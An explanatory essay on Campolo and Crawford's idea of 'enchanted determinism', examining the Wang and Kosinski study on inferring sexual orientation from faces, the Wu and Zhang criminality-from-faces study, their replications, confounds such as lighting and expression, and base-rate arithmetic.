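# Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford on classifiers that infer sexuality and criminality

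## What do Campolo and Crawford argue, and which classifiers do they use as examples?

Enchanted determinism is a way of talking about artificial intelligence (AI) that presents it as beyond explanation yet able to reveal who people are. Campolo and Crawford (2020) introduced the term in *Enchanted Determinism* to describe talk about deep learning, the method behind most current systems for recognising images and speech. They argue that such talk discourages people from questioning how companies and governments use the technology. In their view, the danger is greatest when someone uses the technology to classify people as gay or straight, likely or unlikely to offend, or good or bad credit risks.

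Alexander Campolo works on the history of machine learning and statistics. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago when their article appeared and is now at Durham University, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Alexander Campolo* page. Kate Crawford was then at New York University and Microsoft Research, and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She is now a professor at the University of Southern California, according to her website. Their article, published in a journal of science and technology studies, reports no experiment. They draw their evidence from quotations from researchers and journalists and a close reading of one study of faces.

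### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam." Programmers once wrote the rules for such decisions by hand. In deep learning, they train a model on data instead of programming specific instructions (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021).

Training starts with examples that people have labelled. The program turns each example into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights and adds up the results to produce a score for each category. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. After each batch of examples, the program compares its scores with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the developers stop and test the classifier on examples that weren't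 used in training. Its accuracy is the share of these it classifies correctly.

A deep neural network is a model of this kind with its weights arranged in many layers, each working on the output of the layer before. Campolo and Crawford describe how, given a photograph of a face, the early layers detect small, recurring patterns of pixel values and later layers detect larger and larger combinations of those patterns. Nobody programs in a definition of a nose, and the finished model may recognise faces accurately without using eyes, noses or mouths.

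Training reduces a network's error, and any pattern that correlates with the label can help, whether or not it is relevant. Campolo and Crawford give the background of an image as a common example. If members of one group posed outdoors more often than members of another, the network could use foliage to tell the groups apart, and its accuracy would rise just as it would if it had learned something about the people. Testing on new photographs from the same source would not expose the problem, because the backgrounds would differ between the groups in the same way.

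A developer can know every number in a classifier, and how often it is right, without being able to say what it bases its answers on. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity, not opacity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers do. One of their tools is the probe, a small model used to check whether certain information is present in a given layer. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe can find information the network never uses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) described the field as still limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks.

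### From Weber to prediction without explanation

Campolo and Crawford start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as disenchanted in a 1917 lecture. His word, *Entzauberung*, roughly means the removal of magic. Weber thought that modern people, even when they don't understand the devices around them, trust that no mysterious forces are at work and that one could in principle "master all things by calculation". An ordinary tram passenger, for example, cannot explain how the tram works but assumes that an engineer can.

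Deep learning only partly fits Weber's account of disenchantment. It works entirely by calculation, comes out of the sciences that Weber associated with disenchantment, and extends calculation to parts of social life that used to escape it. Yet the engineers who build deep learning systems cannot fully explain how they work. Campolo and Crawford call the result "a form of power without knowledge".

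One could object that Weber's condition was explanation *in principle*, so the lack of an explanation today doesn't threaten it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Campolo and Crawford quote, said in an interview published in 2018 that researchers were just beginning to get some theoretical understanding of deep learning. Campolo and Crawford answer "Perhaps", and then say that the talk of magic has effects now, whatever theory may come later. That seems a fair reply, but it limits their thesis to a period that better theory could end. Simon and colleagues think such a theory is emerging, though they concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks perform so well.

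Campolo and Crawford next point out that experts themselves use the vocabulary of magic. Russell called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic". Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, wrote in 2012 that successful applications need a good deal of "black art". François Chollet, then at Google, spoke of "folklore and magic spells", and his colleague Ali Rahimi spoke of alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already compared AI to alchemy in 1965, in a report meant to undermine the field's confidence.

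Chollet and Rahimi, unlike some of the others quoted, were complaining. An engineer who says that colleagues are practising alchemy is asking for more explanation, which is close to the opposite of being enchanted. Campolo and Crawford see the difference in tone but think the pattern matters anyway, because insiders, critics and the public all use the same language. Their quotations show that the vocabulary is widespread, but are weaker evidence that people use it for the same purpose each time.

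Russell's remark also concerns a different puzzle from the one a person classified by a machine would care about. Russell was wondering why deep networks do well on new examples *in general*. Some researchers no longer find this so strange. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old theory explains much of it. A very flexible model can still do well on new cases if it has a built-in bias toward simple solutions, and Wilson reproduces some of the supposedly mysterious behaviour with ordinary polynomial curves. He also gives a mathematical limit on how much a model's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. The limit holds with high probability, and it is lower when there are more training examples or when the model can be compressed into a smaller file.

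That guarantee holds whatever features the model uses, even if they are foliage, but it covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples. Wilson's argument therefore makes deep learning somewhat less magical as a method, but it doesn't explain what a particular network relies on when it labels a particular face. Campolo and Crawford move between the two puzzles without distinguishing them, though their case about the classification of people needs only the narrower one, about what a particular network relies on.

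Campolo and Crawford argue that mystery becomes enchantment when a system is also claimed to have superhuman accuracy. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a reporter for *Wired* wrote of machines capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford see instead mathematical optimisation at a scale no human player could match. They contrast the claim of superhuman accuracy with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people notice nothing but a classifier goes badly wrong, as when an image recognition system confidently labels a panda a gibbon.

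The system's accuracy makes an explanation seem optional, and because nobody can explain the system, its accuracy looks like a kind of insight that humans lack. Campolo and Crawford conclude that in such talk "predictive efficacy trumps causal explanation". They trace part of this attitude to earlier enthusiasm for big data, whose advocates held that with enough data one could stop asking about causes and look for useful correlations instead.

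Campolo and Crawford acknowledge that people rely on many things they cannot explain, and they cite work on tacit knowledge, which a skilled person has but cannot put into words. They worry about unexplained judgements on people, because someone who is given only a score and the system's good track record, without a reason, has little to dispute. They then argue that enchantment shields the makers of these systems from responsibility.

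### What "deterministic" means here

Campolo and Crawford do not use "determinism" in "enchanted determinism" in the computer science sense, where a program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Nor do they mean that a classifier's outputs are certain. Classifiers make mistakes, and many give only a probability.

Campolo and Crawford write that deep learning systems "become deterministic" when somebody deploys them "unilaterally in critical social areas" such as healthcare and criminal justice, outside any political or civic process. They mean that a classification fixes who somebody is, and that other people impose it. Suppose a program gives a defendant a 70% chance of offending if released. That leaves a 30% chance that the defendant would not offend. Once a court has classed the defendant as "high risk" and kept them in jail, the decision no longer reflects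 that uncertainty. The defendant had no say in the category and cannot prove the prediction wrong without being released.

Crawford (2021) makes the same point in *Atlas of AI* in terms of proxies, which are things a system measures in place of what it is supposed to detect. An arrest record, for example, may be used as a proxy for crime. She argues that the determinism arises when people mistake the proxy for the truth and apply fixed labels to "a fluid complexity".

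Campolo and Crawford use "deterministic" in slightly different senses. In their formal definition of 2020, it first describes how people talk about deep learning, as giving unprecedented access to people's identities, emotions and social character. In the next sentence, it describes what happens when institutions use the systems. Crawford adds a third sense in the book, where she writes of patterns that people think they can apply "with predictive certainty", though she reports this certainty only as something people claim. Determinism doesn't require enchantment, since a court could use a simple points table that anybody can read and still fix defendants in categories they cannot escape. The two halves of the term belong together only if enchantment makes imposed classifications harder to fight, and the definition alone cannot show that it does.

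Use of the term has also widened since 2020. The article is about deep learning, but the book applies the term to AI systems generally. *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), a paper on design, and Thomasen and Kellen's law article *Smoke & Mirrors* (2025) do the same.

### "Flatland" and the prediction of identity

In the part of the article about people, headed "Flatland", Campolo and Crawford go back to American military research in the Second World War, when engineers working on problems such as aiming guns learned to treat prediction as extracting a clean signal from noise. They think AI has extended this approach to society. To predict something about a person, a developer reduces a complicated situation to a set of inputs and a label, and treats everything else as noise. They call this flattening. In the book, Crawford uses "enchanted determinism" as the name for the flattening itself, and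 Jansen and Pooley read her that way in their review of it, *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*.

The article lists four applications in which somebody predicts a social characteristic:

- sexual orientation from a photograph of a face, in a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018);
- whether a person will commit a crime after release on bail, in a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018);
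- whether a person is a credit risk, for which the source is a 2017 piece in the trade paper *American Banker*;
- whether a crime was "gang-related", in a study by Sungyong Seo and colleagues (2018).

Campolo and Crawford make the same claim about all of these classifiers, that the identities they infer are relational and contextual and "change over time and context". This is perhaps easiest to see with criminality, because what counts as a crime depends on the legislature. Campolo and Crawford mention countries in which homosexuality is illegal. A gay man who crosses a border may become a criminal with no change in his face or his conduct. Sexuality is harder, and they say that the question of what determines it is too complicated for them to settle. They rely more on criticism of the labels. Wang and Kosinski took theirs from what people had said about themselves on a dating site; crime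 records are racially skewed; gang databases are notoriously inaccurate. A classifier learns to reproduce whatever labels its developers supply, so a good score shows that it can predict the label, and users have to decide for themselves what the label shows about the person.

This is a sound warning, but it does not show that prediction must fail. Loan defaults depend on contracts, wages and bankruptcy law, all of which change, yet lenders still predict them with some success. A category can be entirely social and still correspond to regular patterns in data from one place and period. The warning does give reason to doubt that the classifier has found a fixed inner fact about a person that would hold in another country or decade.

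Campolo and Crawford examine only the study of sexual orientation at length. Its researchers compared a deep learning system with human judges, reported that the system did better, and offered a disputed hormonal theory as a possible reason. Campolo and Crawford mention the bail, credit and gang studies in a single sentence, with a few words on the quality of crime and gang data, and do not explain how any of them worked.

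The article also doesn't cite Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who claimed in 2016 that they could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Readers might assume it does, because *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* treats that study and Wang and Kosinski's as a pair, and Crawford has attacked it elsewhere. She called it "literal phrenology" in a remark to a reporter, quoted in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018). She also cites the study in a note to her book, at a passage where she calls criminality a socially determined category.

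### Systems that succeed

Campolo and Crawford say that enchanted determinism operates when AI systems succeed, at least by "the narrow engineering criteria selected by their creators". They distinguish this from the complaint that companies oversell AI, which other scholars had already made. They cite those scholars with approval, including M. C. Elish and danah boyd, who had written about rhetoric that goes far beyond what the methods can do.

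A developer could answer a complaint about hype by showing that the classifier is as accurate as advertised, but that wouldn't answer Campolo and Crawford, because a true and impressive accuracy figure leads people to stop asking how the system reached its answers, who chose the categories, and whether anyone should be sorting people this way. Success by these criteria means a score on a test that the developers designed, with labels and a comparison they chose, and a system can pass that test without doing what its users suppose.

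Debunking a classifier therefore does not confirm Campolo and Crawford's thesis. If a system meant to read character from faces turns out to be picking up on the lighting, its makers were wrong about what it does. That is a serious error, but ordinary scientific criticism can deal with it. Campolo and Crawford make a more distinctive claim about classifiers that remain accurate by their makers' measure even though nobody can explain why.

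## What did the study of sexual orientation show, and does the critique of it hold?

Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* that a classifier was better than human judges at telling gay people from straight people in dating photographs. Two later researchers found a similar but mostly weaker signal in photographs they had collected themselves. They also found that lighting and colour account for part of the signal, which makes it harder to believe that the program detected traces of hormone exposure before birth. Campolo and Crawford were right to distrust that explanation, though some of their objections are better than others.

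### From a photograph to a score

The study used 35,326 photographs that white men and women had posted on an American dating site. Wang and Kosinski took each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they said they were looking for, and left out bisexual people. They used Face++, a commercial face-detection program, to find and crop the faces, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check gender and race. Kosinski and Wang say in *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, that they tried to get a more diverse sample and could not.

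Wang and Kosinski then ran each face through VGG-Face, a deep neural network that other researchers had built to recognise individuals. Its makers trained it on a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, according to *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis that repeated Wang and Kosinski's procedure. Without its last layer, the network turns a face into 4,096 numbers instead of a name. Wang and Kosinski compressed these numbers and fed them into a logistic regression, a simple model that turns their weighted sum into a probability that the person is gay. They fitted the regression on 95% of the people, used it to score the other 5%, and repeated this with a different 5% each time until they had scored everyone.

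Only the regression learned from labels of sexual orientation. Nobody trained a deep network to detect it, though the study's title may suggest otherwise. Anyone can read the regression's weights, but they apply to numbers from VGG-Face that have no names and no obvious meaning. The puzzle that Campolo and Crawford describe therefore lies almost entirely in VGG-Face.

The classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women from one photograph, while human judges scored 61% and 54%. With five photographs of each person, the classifier reached 91% and 83%. The authors gave 74% for women from one photograph in an early abstract, and The Society Pages, a sociology website, repeated that figure. The authors' reply to critics doesn't explain the change.

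### What 81% means

These percentages are AUCs. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing gives 50%. Campolo and Crawford write that the networks could correctly identify men's sexuality "81% of the time", which sounds as if the program had labelled 81 men in every 100 correctly. But the classifier didn't have to label individual men to get that figure.

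Kosinski and Wang are not consistent about this either. They describe the comparison of pairs correctly in one place, but in another they call 91% the model's "accuracy" and concede that calling everybody straight would do better, at about 93%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 91% is an AUC and the 93% is the share of people labelled correctly. A rule that calls everybody straight cannot rank anyone, so its AUC is 50%.

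If the scores of gay men and of straight men each follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 81% then means a *d* of about 1.24. A user who flags everyone scoring above the midpoint between the averages would classify about 73% of each group correctly.

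If the classifier were applied to 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay, it would flag about 51 of the gay men and 249 of the 930 straight men. Only 17% of the 300 men flagged would be gay.

When a user flags fewer people, a larger share of those flagged are gay. Kosinski and Wang give an example with the same base rate and an AUC of 91%, roughly what they achieved with five photographs. In it, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. The bell-curve assumption gives almost the same numbers (44, 22 and nine), so it seems reasonable. For a single photograph, the same assumption gives about 30 gay men in the top 100, compared with seven in a random 100.

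Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, make a more pessimistic case about base rates. They assume that 4% of people are gay and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Only 27% of the people it flags would then be gay. They add that Wang and Kosinski's results don't suggest that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That is too strong as a general claim, because the share depends on how many people are flagged. Even at a base rate of 4%, the bell curves for five photographs put seven or eight gay men in the top ten. But this estimate assumes that the classifier would work as well on the general population as on users of one dating site, which Wang and Kosinski's study could not show.

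### Did accuracy replace explanation?

Campolo and Crawford treat the study as a case of accuracy replacing causal explanation. They quote its conclusion that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. That is certainly the language of enchantment, but the study also includes some effort to find out what the classifier was using, which Campolo and Crawford do not discuss.

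In one method, Kosinski and Wang averaged the faces that the classifier rated most and least likely to be gay. They reported that the average gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the average straight man. The average lesbian had a larger jaw, a smaller forehead and less eye make-up than the average straight woman. The straight men and the lesbians also had a shadow across the forehead, which Kosinski and Wang traced to baseball caps.

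They built a second classifier that ignored colour and texture and used only the positions of points on the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Leuner reports that it scored 85% for men and 70% for women with five photographs. With the outline alone, it scored 75% for men and 63% for women. This classifier is much less mysterious than VGG-Face, because a person can say what each of its measurements is.

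So the study partly describes the signal but does not identify its cause. A jaw can look narrow in a photograph because of bone, a smile or the height of the camera. Campolo and Crawford are right that accuracy can't show which of these is responsible, and this is where the study brought in biology.

### The hormone theory

Prenatal hormone theory holds that same-sex attraction comes from unusually low exposure to androgens, a group of hormones, in male fetuses and unusually high exposure in female ones. Androgens also affect how the face develops, so the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. Wang and Kosinski said that their findings were consistent with the theory.

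Campolo and Crawford's best objection to the study is that consistency with a theory about hormones before birth is no substitute for evidence of a biological mechanism. A finding supports a theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false, and people can also look more or less masculine because of how they dress, groom and pose, such as by wearing a baseball cap. The study's own results support this objection. Used alone, a gender classifier's rating of how masculine or feminine a face looked could detect gay men with 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%. Most of what the main classifier found must have been something else, or at least something that a gender classifier doesn't measure.

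Kosinski and Wang's replies weaken their position further. They say that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation, although they had written in an abstract that the findings "advance our understanding" of those origins. They also say that agreement with the theory makes the classifier more credible. But it is circular to use a disputed theory to support a classifier and then use the classifier's output to support the theory.

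In a footnote, Campolo and Crawford also object that Wang and Kosinski call the theory "widely accepted" while citing papers that don't support this. They quote two of those papers. Jannini and colleagues (2010) concluded that there was "no clear evidence of a specific determinant of homosexuality" and that several factors probably interact, which undercuts the phrase "widely accepted". The passage from Udry and Chantala (2006) is less useful to them, because it says that researchers have not consistently found *genetic* markers for homosexuality, and a theory about hormones could be true even so. That paper's title would have been better evidence, since it states that masculinity and femininity predict sexual orientation in men "but not in women", whereas Wang and Kosinski applied the theory to both.

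### The comparison with human judges

Campolo and Crawford also say that beating one group of Mechanical Turk workers "tells us very little about human capacities in general". They have a point, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs from the same website, and no ordinary person has had that practice. People also do better with more information. Leuner cites a 1999 experiment in which judges who watched ten-second silent videos reached 70% accuracy.

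However, the workers were not unusually bad at judging still photographs. Kosinski and Wang answer that their workers did about as well as the judges in earlier studies that used standardised laboratory photographs. In an experiment that Gelman and colleagues describe, 24 students judged photographs of 400 people, half of them gay, and were right 60% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about what even that modest success shows. One group found that, in their own materials, the photographs of gay people were of higher quality than those of straight people, and concluded that judges might be responding to this difference. Rule, Johnson and Freeman replied in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, where they tested the photographs from 61 of their own studies and defended the earlier results. The study of sexual orientation probably did show that a trained classifier can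 get more information from a dating photograph than an untrained person can, but it did not show that the extra information came from the face.

### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

Soon after the study became public, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a more mundane explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions about themselves, such as whether they wore glasses or eyeshadow. Straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear make-up. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often, and more often liked how they looked in them. Straight men were more likely to work outdoors and, at most ages, to have substantial facial hair. According to Leuner's summary of the results, eight yes-or-no questions were enough to reach an AUC of 70% for women, which is about what Wang and Kosinski got from a photograph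 and a deep network.

Grooming cannot easily explain the results of the classifier that used only the shape of the face, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera angle as an explanation. Photographing a face from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Wang and Kosinski had found that straight men's faces differed from gay men's in the same ways. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower, the classifier could be picking up camera angle rather than anatomy.

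Gelman and colleagues argue more generally that people on a dating site want possible partners to know their orientation, and choose pictures accordingly. A researcher who treats such a picture as a neutral measurement of a face ignores the context that gave it its meaning. They don't reject the classification results, but they think Wang and Kosinski's speculations about biology have little to do with the data. Wang and Kosinski had suggested, for example, that straight men's darker faces might reflect higher testosterone, but the difference could just as well come from gay men editing their photographs more.

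Kosinski and Wang have three main replies. The first is that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person across different pictures, so it relies on features that do not change. The second is that heatmaps showed that the classifier used the face and ignored the background. The third is that the classifier did about as well on photographs from Facebook, though Gelman and colleagues say that it did less well there. The Facebook test used around 900 men who had liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay", so they too were open about their orientation.

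### What the replications found

Leuner collected 20,910 photographs from dating sites, this time of people from many countries and several racial groups. His deep-network classifier worked, but better for women than for men, the reverse of the original result. The outline of the face was among the worst clues in his data, though Wang and Kosinski had found it to be among the best. This is a problem for the hormone theory, because they had relied on the outline as something people cannot easily alter.

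He then shrank each picture to a five-by-five grid of colours, which shows no facial features, and fitted a regression to the colours without using a deep network. The regression came within five percentage points of the deep network for both sexes.

Leuner also tested some of the rival explanations and found little support for them. When he balanced the gay and straight men for facial hair, and separately for glasses, the classifier was almost as accurate as before. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, though he had already discarded pictures with steep angles. But his data have a serious weakness. All his photographs of straight people came from one site, and about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people he downloaded came from two sites that cater only to gay people. If the sites compress or process images differently, his classifiers may have partly learned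 to recognise the website, as Leuner himself points out.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Dawei Wang avoided this problem by taking gay and straight users from a single American site. He followed the original procedure on about 15,000 white users, matched for age and number of photographs. He also tried a regression on twelve aspects of how people present themselves, including smiling, glasses and head angle. The table gives the AUCs from all three studies.

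| Study | What the classifier used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | Deep network, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| | Deep network, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| Leuner | Deep network, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| | Deep network, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| | Shape of the face, one photograph | 62% | 72% |
| | 25 blocks of colour, one photograph | 63% | 72% |
| Dawei Wang | Deep network, average over each person's photographs | 66% | 70% |
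| | Deep network, five photographs | 80% | 73% |
| | Twelve aspects of self-presentation | 55% | 61% |

Dawei Wang then blacked out the middle of every picture with larger and larger rectangles, retraining the classifier each time. It did better than chance even when only a thin border was left, 3.3% of the image. He also found that both the face and the background were brighter in gay men's photographs than in straight men's, and darker in lesbians' photographs than in straight women's. This suggests that the difference in brightness that Yilun Wang and Kosinski had noticed comes from lighting or editing, not skin. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), the published version of this work, reports that a classifier could do better than chance using only the average brightness of red, green and blue.

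These results count against the claim that VGG-Face captures only fixed features of the face, because its 4,096 numbers still carry information about the background when no face is visible. The results do not prove that the original classifier relied on backgrounds, because Dawei Wang fitted a new regression to each set of altered pictures. He showed that the information is available, but a classifier given a whole face might use it very little. Nobody has yet measured how much of the original 81% is due to anatomy and how much to presentation.

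Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications, which they are if the claim is that photographs from dating sites reveal something about orientation. Kosinski and Wang also point out, correctly, that the threat to privacy remains even if the whole signal comes from grooming and fashion. But in that case the study provides no evidence about the role of hormones.

A doubt about the original data also remains unresolved. In a blog post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published a reanalysis by anonymous critics. They could not reproduce the number of people listed in the study, and when they reshuffled the posted data and ran the study's code, every AUC fell below 57%. Gelman had not checked their work, and the original researchers had added noise to the posted data and reordered some of it to protect the people in it. An error in the reshuffling could also produce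 AUCs this low. The two replications make it unlikely that there was no signal at all, but they do not confirm a figure as high as 81% for men.

A cleaner test would use photographs of everybody taken in the same room, with the same lighting and a neutral expression. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, came closer to this by using expressionless faces and controlling for demographics and self-presentation. They report that both the software and human raters could still predict political orientation. This makes it harder to claim that such classifiers never find anything in the face itself. But political orientation is a different trait, and the result does not show how much of the signal in the dating photographs would remain under the same conditions.

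## Can a classifier recognise criminals, and what do the authors say about attempts to do so?

The best-known attempt to recognise criminals by their faces does not show that a classifier can do it, because the photographs of criminals and of other people came from different sources. Crawford called that study pseudoscience when it appeared. In their 2020 article, she and Campolo instead cite two other crime studies, one on bail and one on gangs. Neither uses faces, and the bail study doesn't use deep learning, although Campolo and Crawford treat it as if it did.

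### Wu and Zhang's classifiers

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. They counted 730 of the men as criminals. Police had published 330 of these as wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 in confidence. Wu and Zhang used a program to collect the remaining 1,126 photographs from the web, including pictures of waiters, taxi drivers, lawyers and professors.

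In their abstract they say that nearly half the men were convicted criminals, but 730 is 39% of the men, and the wanted suspects among those 730 may never have stood trial. Their breakdown of the crimes lists 235 violent offenders and 536 non-violent ones, which makes 771, not 730.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, turned it grey and evened out the brightness. They then trained four kinds of classifier. Three were older methods that worked from measurements the researchers had chosen, such as the positions of the eye corners:

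- logistic regression;
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a face the label of the most similar faces in the training set;
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups.

The fourth classifier, a deep neural network designed for images, worked from the picture itself. It did best, classifying 89.5% of the men correctly, with an AUC of 95%. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have been right about 61% of them.

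Most of this result did not depend on deep learning. In a revised version of the paper, logistic regression reached about 84% using only the positions of points on the face.

Wu and Zhang also looked for the features that best separated the two groups. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip, a slightly shorter distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and a narrower angle between two lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Wu and Zhang report that the lip was 23.4% more curved and the angle 19.6% smaller, but the averages they print give 19.6% for the lip and 23.4% for the angle. Because they had rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1, the percentages don't show how different the faces looked.

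Wu and Zhang claimed that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever", and that it might find nuances "below the cognitive threshold of most untrained nonexperts". Campolo and Crawford quote a very similar sentence by Wang and Kosinski, about faces containing more than the brain can perceive. Wu and Zhang's paper would have been a good example of enchanted talk for the 2020 article.

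### What else could separate the photographs

The non-criminals in Wu and Zhang's photographs may simply have been smiling. A smile spreads the corners of the mouth, which widens the angle at the nose, and it straightens the upper lip. The wider angle and straighter lip are two of the three differences that Wu and Zhang found, as Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a 2017 university course, points out. In their six sample photographs, the three criminals frown or scowl and the three other men smile faintly. The average faces in the paper seem to show the same contrast.

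The course's teachers had only these few pictures, so they could not count the smiles in the whole collection. Smiling doesn't explain the difference in the eyes, either. The teachers also suggest that the classifier may have learned which faces make a conviction more likely, citing research in which juries convicted unattractive defendants more often.

Wu and Zhang answered their critics in May 2017 in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, saying that they had controlled for smiles but not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the average faces of the non-criminals, only faces that were "somewhat more relaxed". This concedes most of the critics' point, since a relaxed mouth is also an expression. A man may well look tenser in a government identity photograph than in one for his employer's website.

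Some critics noticed white collars on some of the men but not others. Wu and Zhang reply that they cropped the clothes out before training, so clothing probably wasn't the cause. But they apologise for having no data on the men's social and economic status, and expect that their classifiers would do worse if they could control for it. They also call it "a serious oversight" to have taken court convictions at face value.

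The reply also confirms that the two sets of photographs came from different sources. The criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. Wu and Zhang defend the result with two tests, but neither addresses this difference in source.

In one test they relabelled the photographs at random and retrained the classifiers, which then did no better than chance. This is evidence against overfitting, where a flexible program learns chance patterns in a small sample. But the test can't show whether the original classifiers learned from the faces or from the source of the photographs. If police photographs differ systematically from website photographs, a classifier could learn that difference, and its accuracy would also fall to chance once the labels were shuffled.

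In the other test, they added visible noise to the pictures to mask any trace of particular cameras. The deep network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%, still well above 61%. Camera traces alone therefore probably don't explain the result, but this noise doesn't remove facial expressions.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how accurate a classifier can be when the pictures for each label come from a different source. They labelled 1,721 police mugshots "criminal" and 1,721 pictures from a standard research collection "non-criminal". They then trained a support vector machine on the directions of the edges in small patches of each picture, and it classified 95.9% of the test pictures correctly. When they gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, whose subjects probably had few or no convictions, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

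The mugshots in the experiment were scans of printed photographs, a cruder difference than any in Wu and Zhang's data. The experiment shows how such a result can arise but does not prove that Wu and Zhang's arose this way. It more closely resembles Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, which reported 97% accuracy. All of Hashemi and Hall's photos of criminals came from one collection of scanned mugshots, and their photos of everybody else came from five other collections. A mugshot also records an arrest, so the person in it may never have been convicted. The journal has since retracted the paper. In 2020 Harrisburg University took down a press release in which it said that software could predict criminality from a face with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias".

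### Could any such classifier work?

Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no such classifier could ever succeed. They imagine five photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. Someone has to label each photograph before training. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals, while changing the label partway through assumes that an intention, an act or a verdict alters the face. The law can also change, as it did when American states made marital rape a crime between the 1970s and the 1990s.

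This is a good argument against a fixed criminal nature that shows in the face, but it doesn't prove that a classifier can't do better than chance. Young men commit more crime than old women, and a photograph shows a person's rough age and usually their sex. A classifier could use these clues to predict convictions without finding a criminal type. Wu and Zhang studied only men, but the men were aged 18 to 55, a range wide enough for age to be a useful clue.

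Bowyer and colleagues mention a 2018 Cornell University study in which people judged photographs from a single source and did slightly better than chance at telling who had a conviction. The study's author thought that things other than the face probably explained many of their decisions. For anyone who still wants to try recognising criminals from their faces, Bowyer and colleagues suggest using photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or of two similar-looking people cropped from the same group picture.

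### How many of the men flagged would be criminals

Wu and Zhang accuse the press of a mistake about base rates. A reader who sees a figure of 89% may suppose that a man whom the classifier flags has a nine in ten chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang calculate the chance with Bayes' theorem:

share of flagged men who are criminals = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *h* is the share of criminals whom the classifier flags, *f* is the share of other men whom it flags, and *b* is the base rate. Wu and Zhang set *h* at 89%, *f* at 7% and *b* at 0.36%, which they call China's crime rate. With these values, the probability that a flagged man is a criminal is 4.39%.

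The 89% appears to be the classifier's overall accuracy, not the share of criminals it caught. If it wrongly flagged 7% of the non-criminals and was right about 89.5% of all 1,856 men, it must have caught about 84% of the criminals. Among 100,000 men, 360 of them criminals, it would then flag about 303 criminals and 6,975 others. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal falls to 4.2%, so reading the 89% as the share of criminals caught makes little difference to the result.

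The base rate matters more. A crime rate normally counts the offences in one year across a whole population, including women and children, but the study labelled a man criminal if he had a conviction or a wanted notice from any year. If 5% of adult men had such a record, about 39% of the men the classifier flagged would have one.

The false positive rate is just as uncertain, because Wu and Zhang measured it on photographs from websites. Bowyer and colleagues saw a rate of 63% when they changed photo collections. If Wu and Zhang's rate rose that high, only about one in 200 of the men flagged would be a criminal, even at their base rate.

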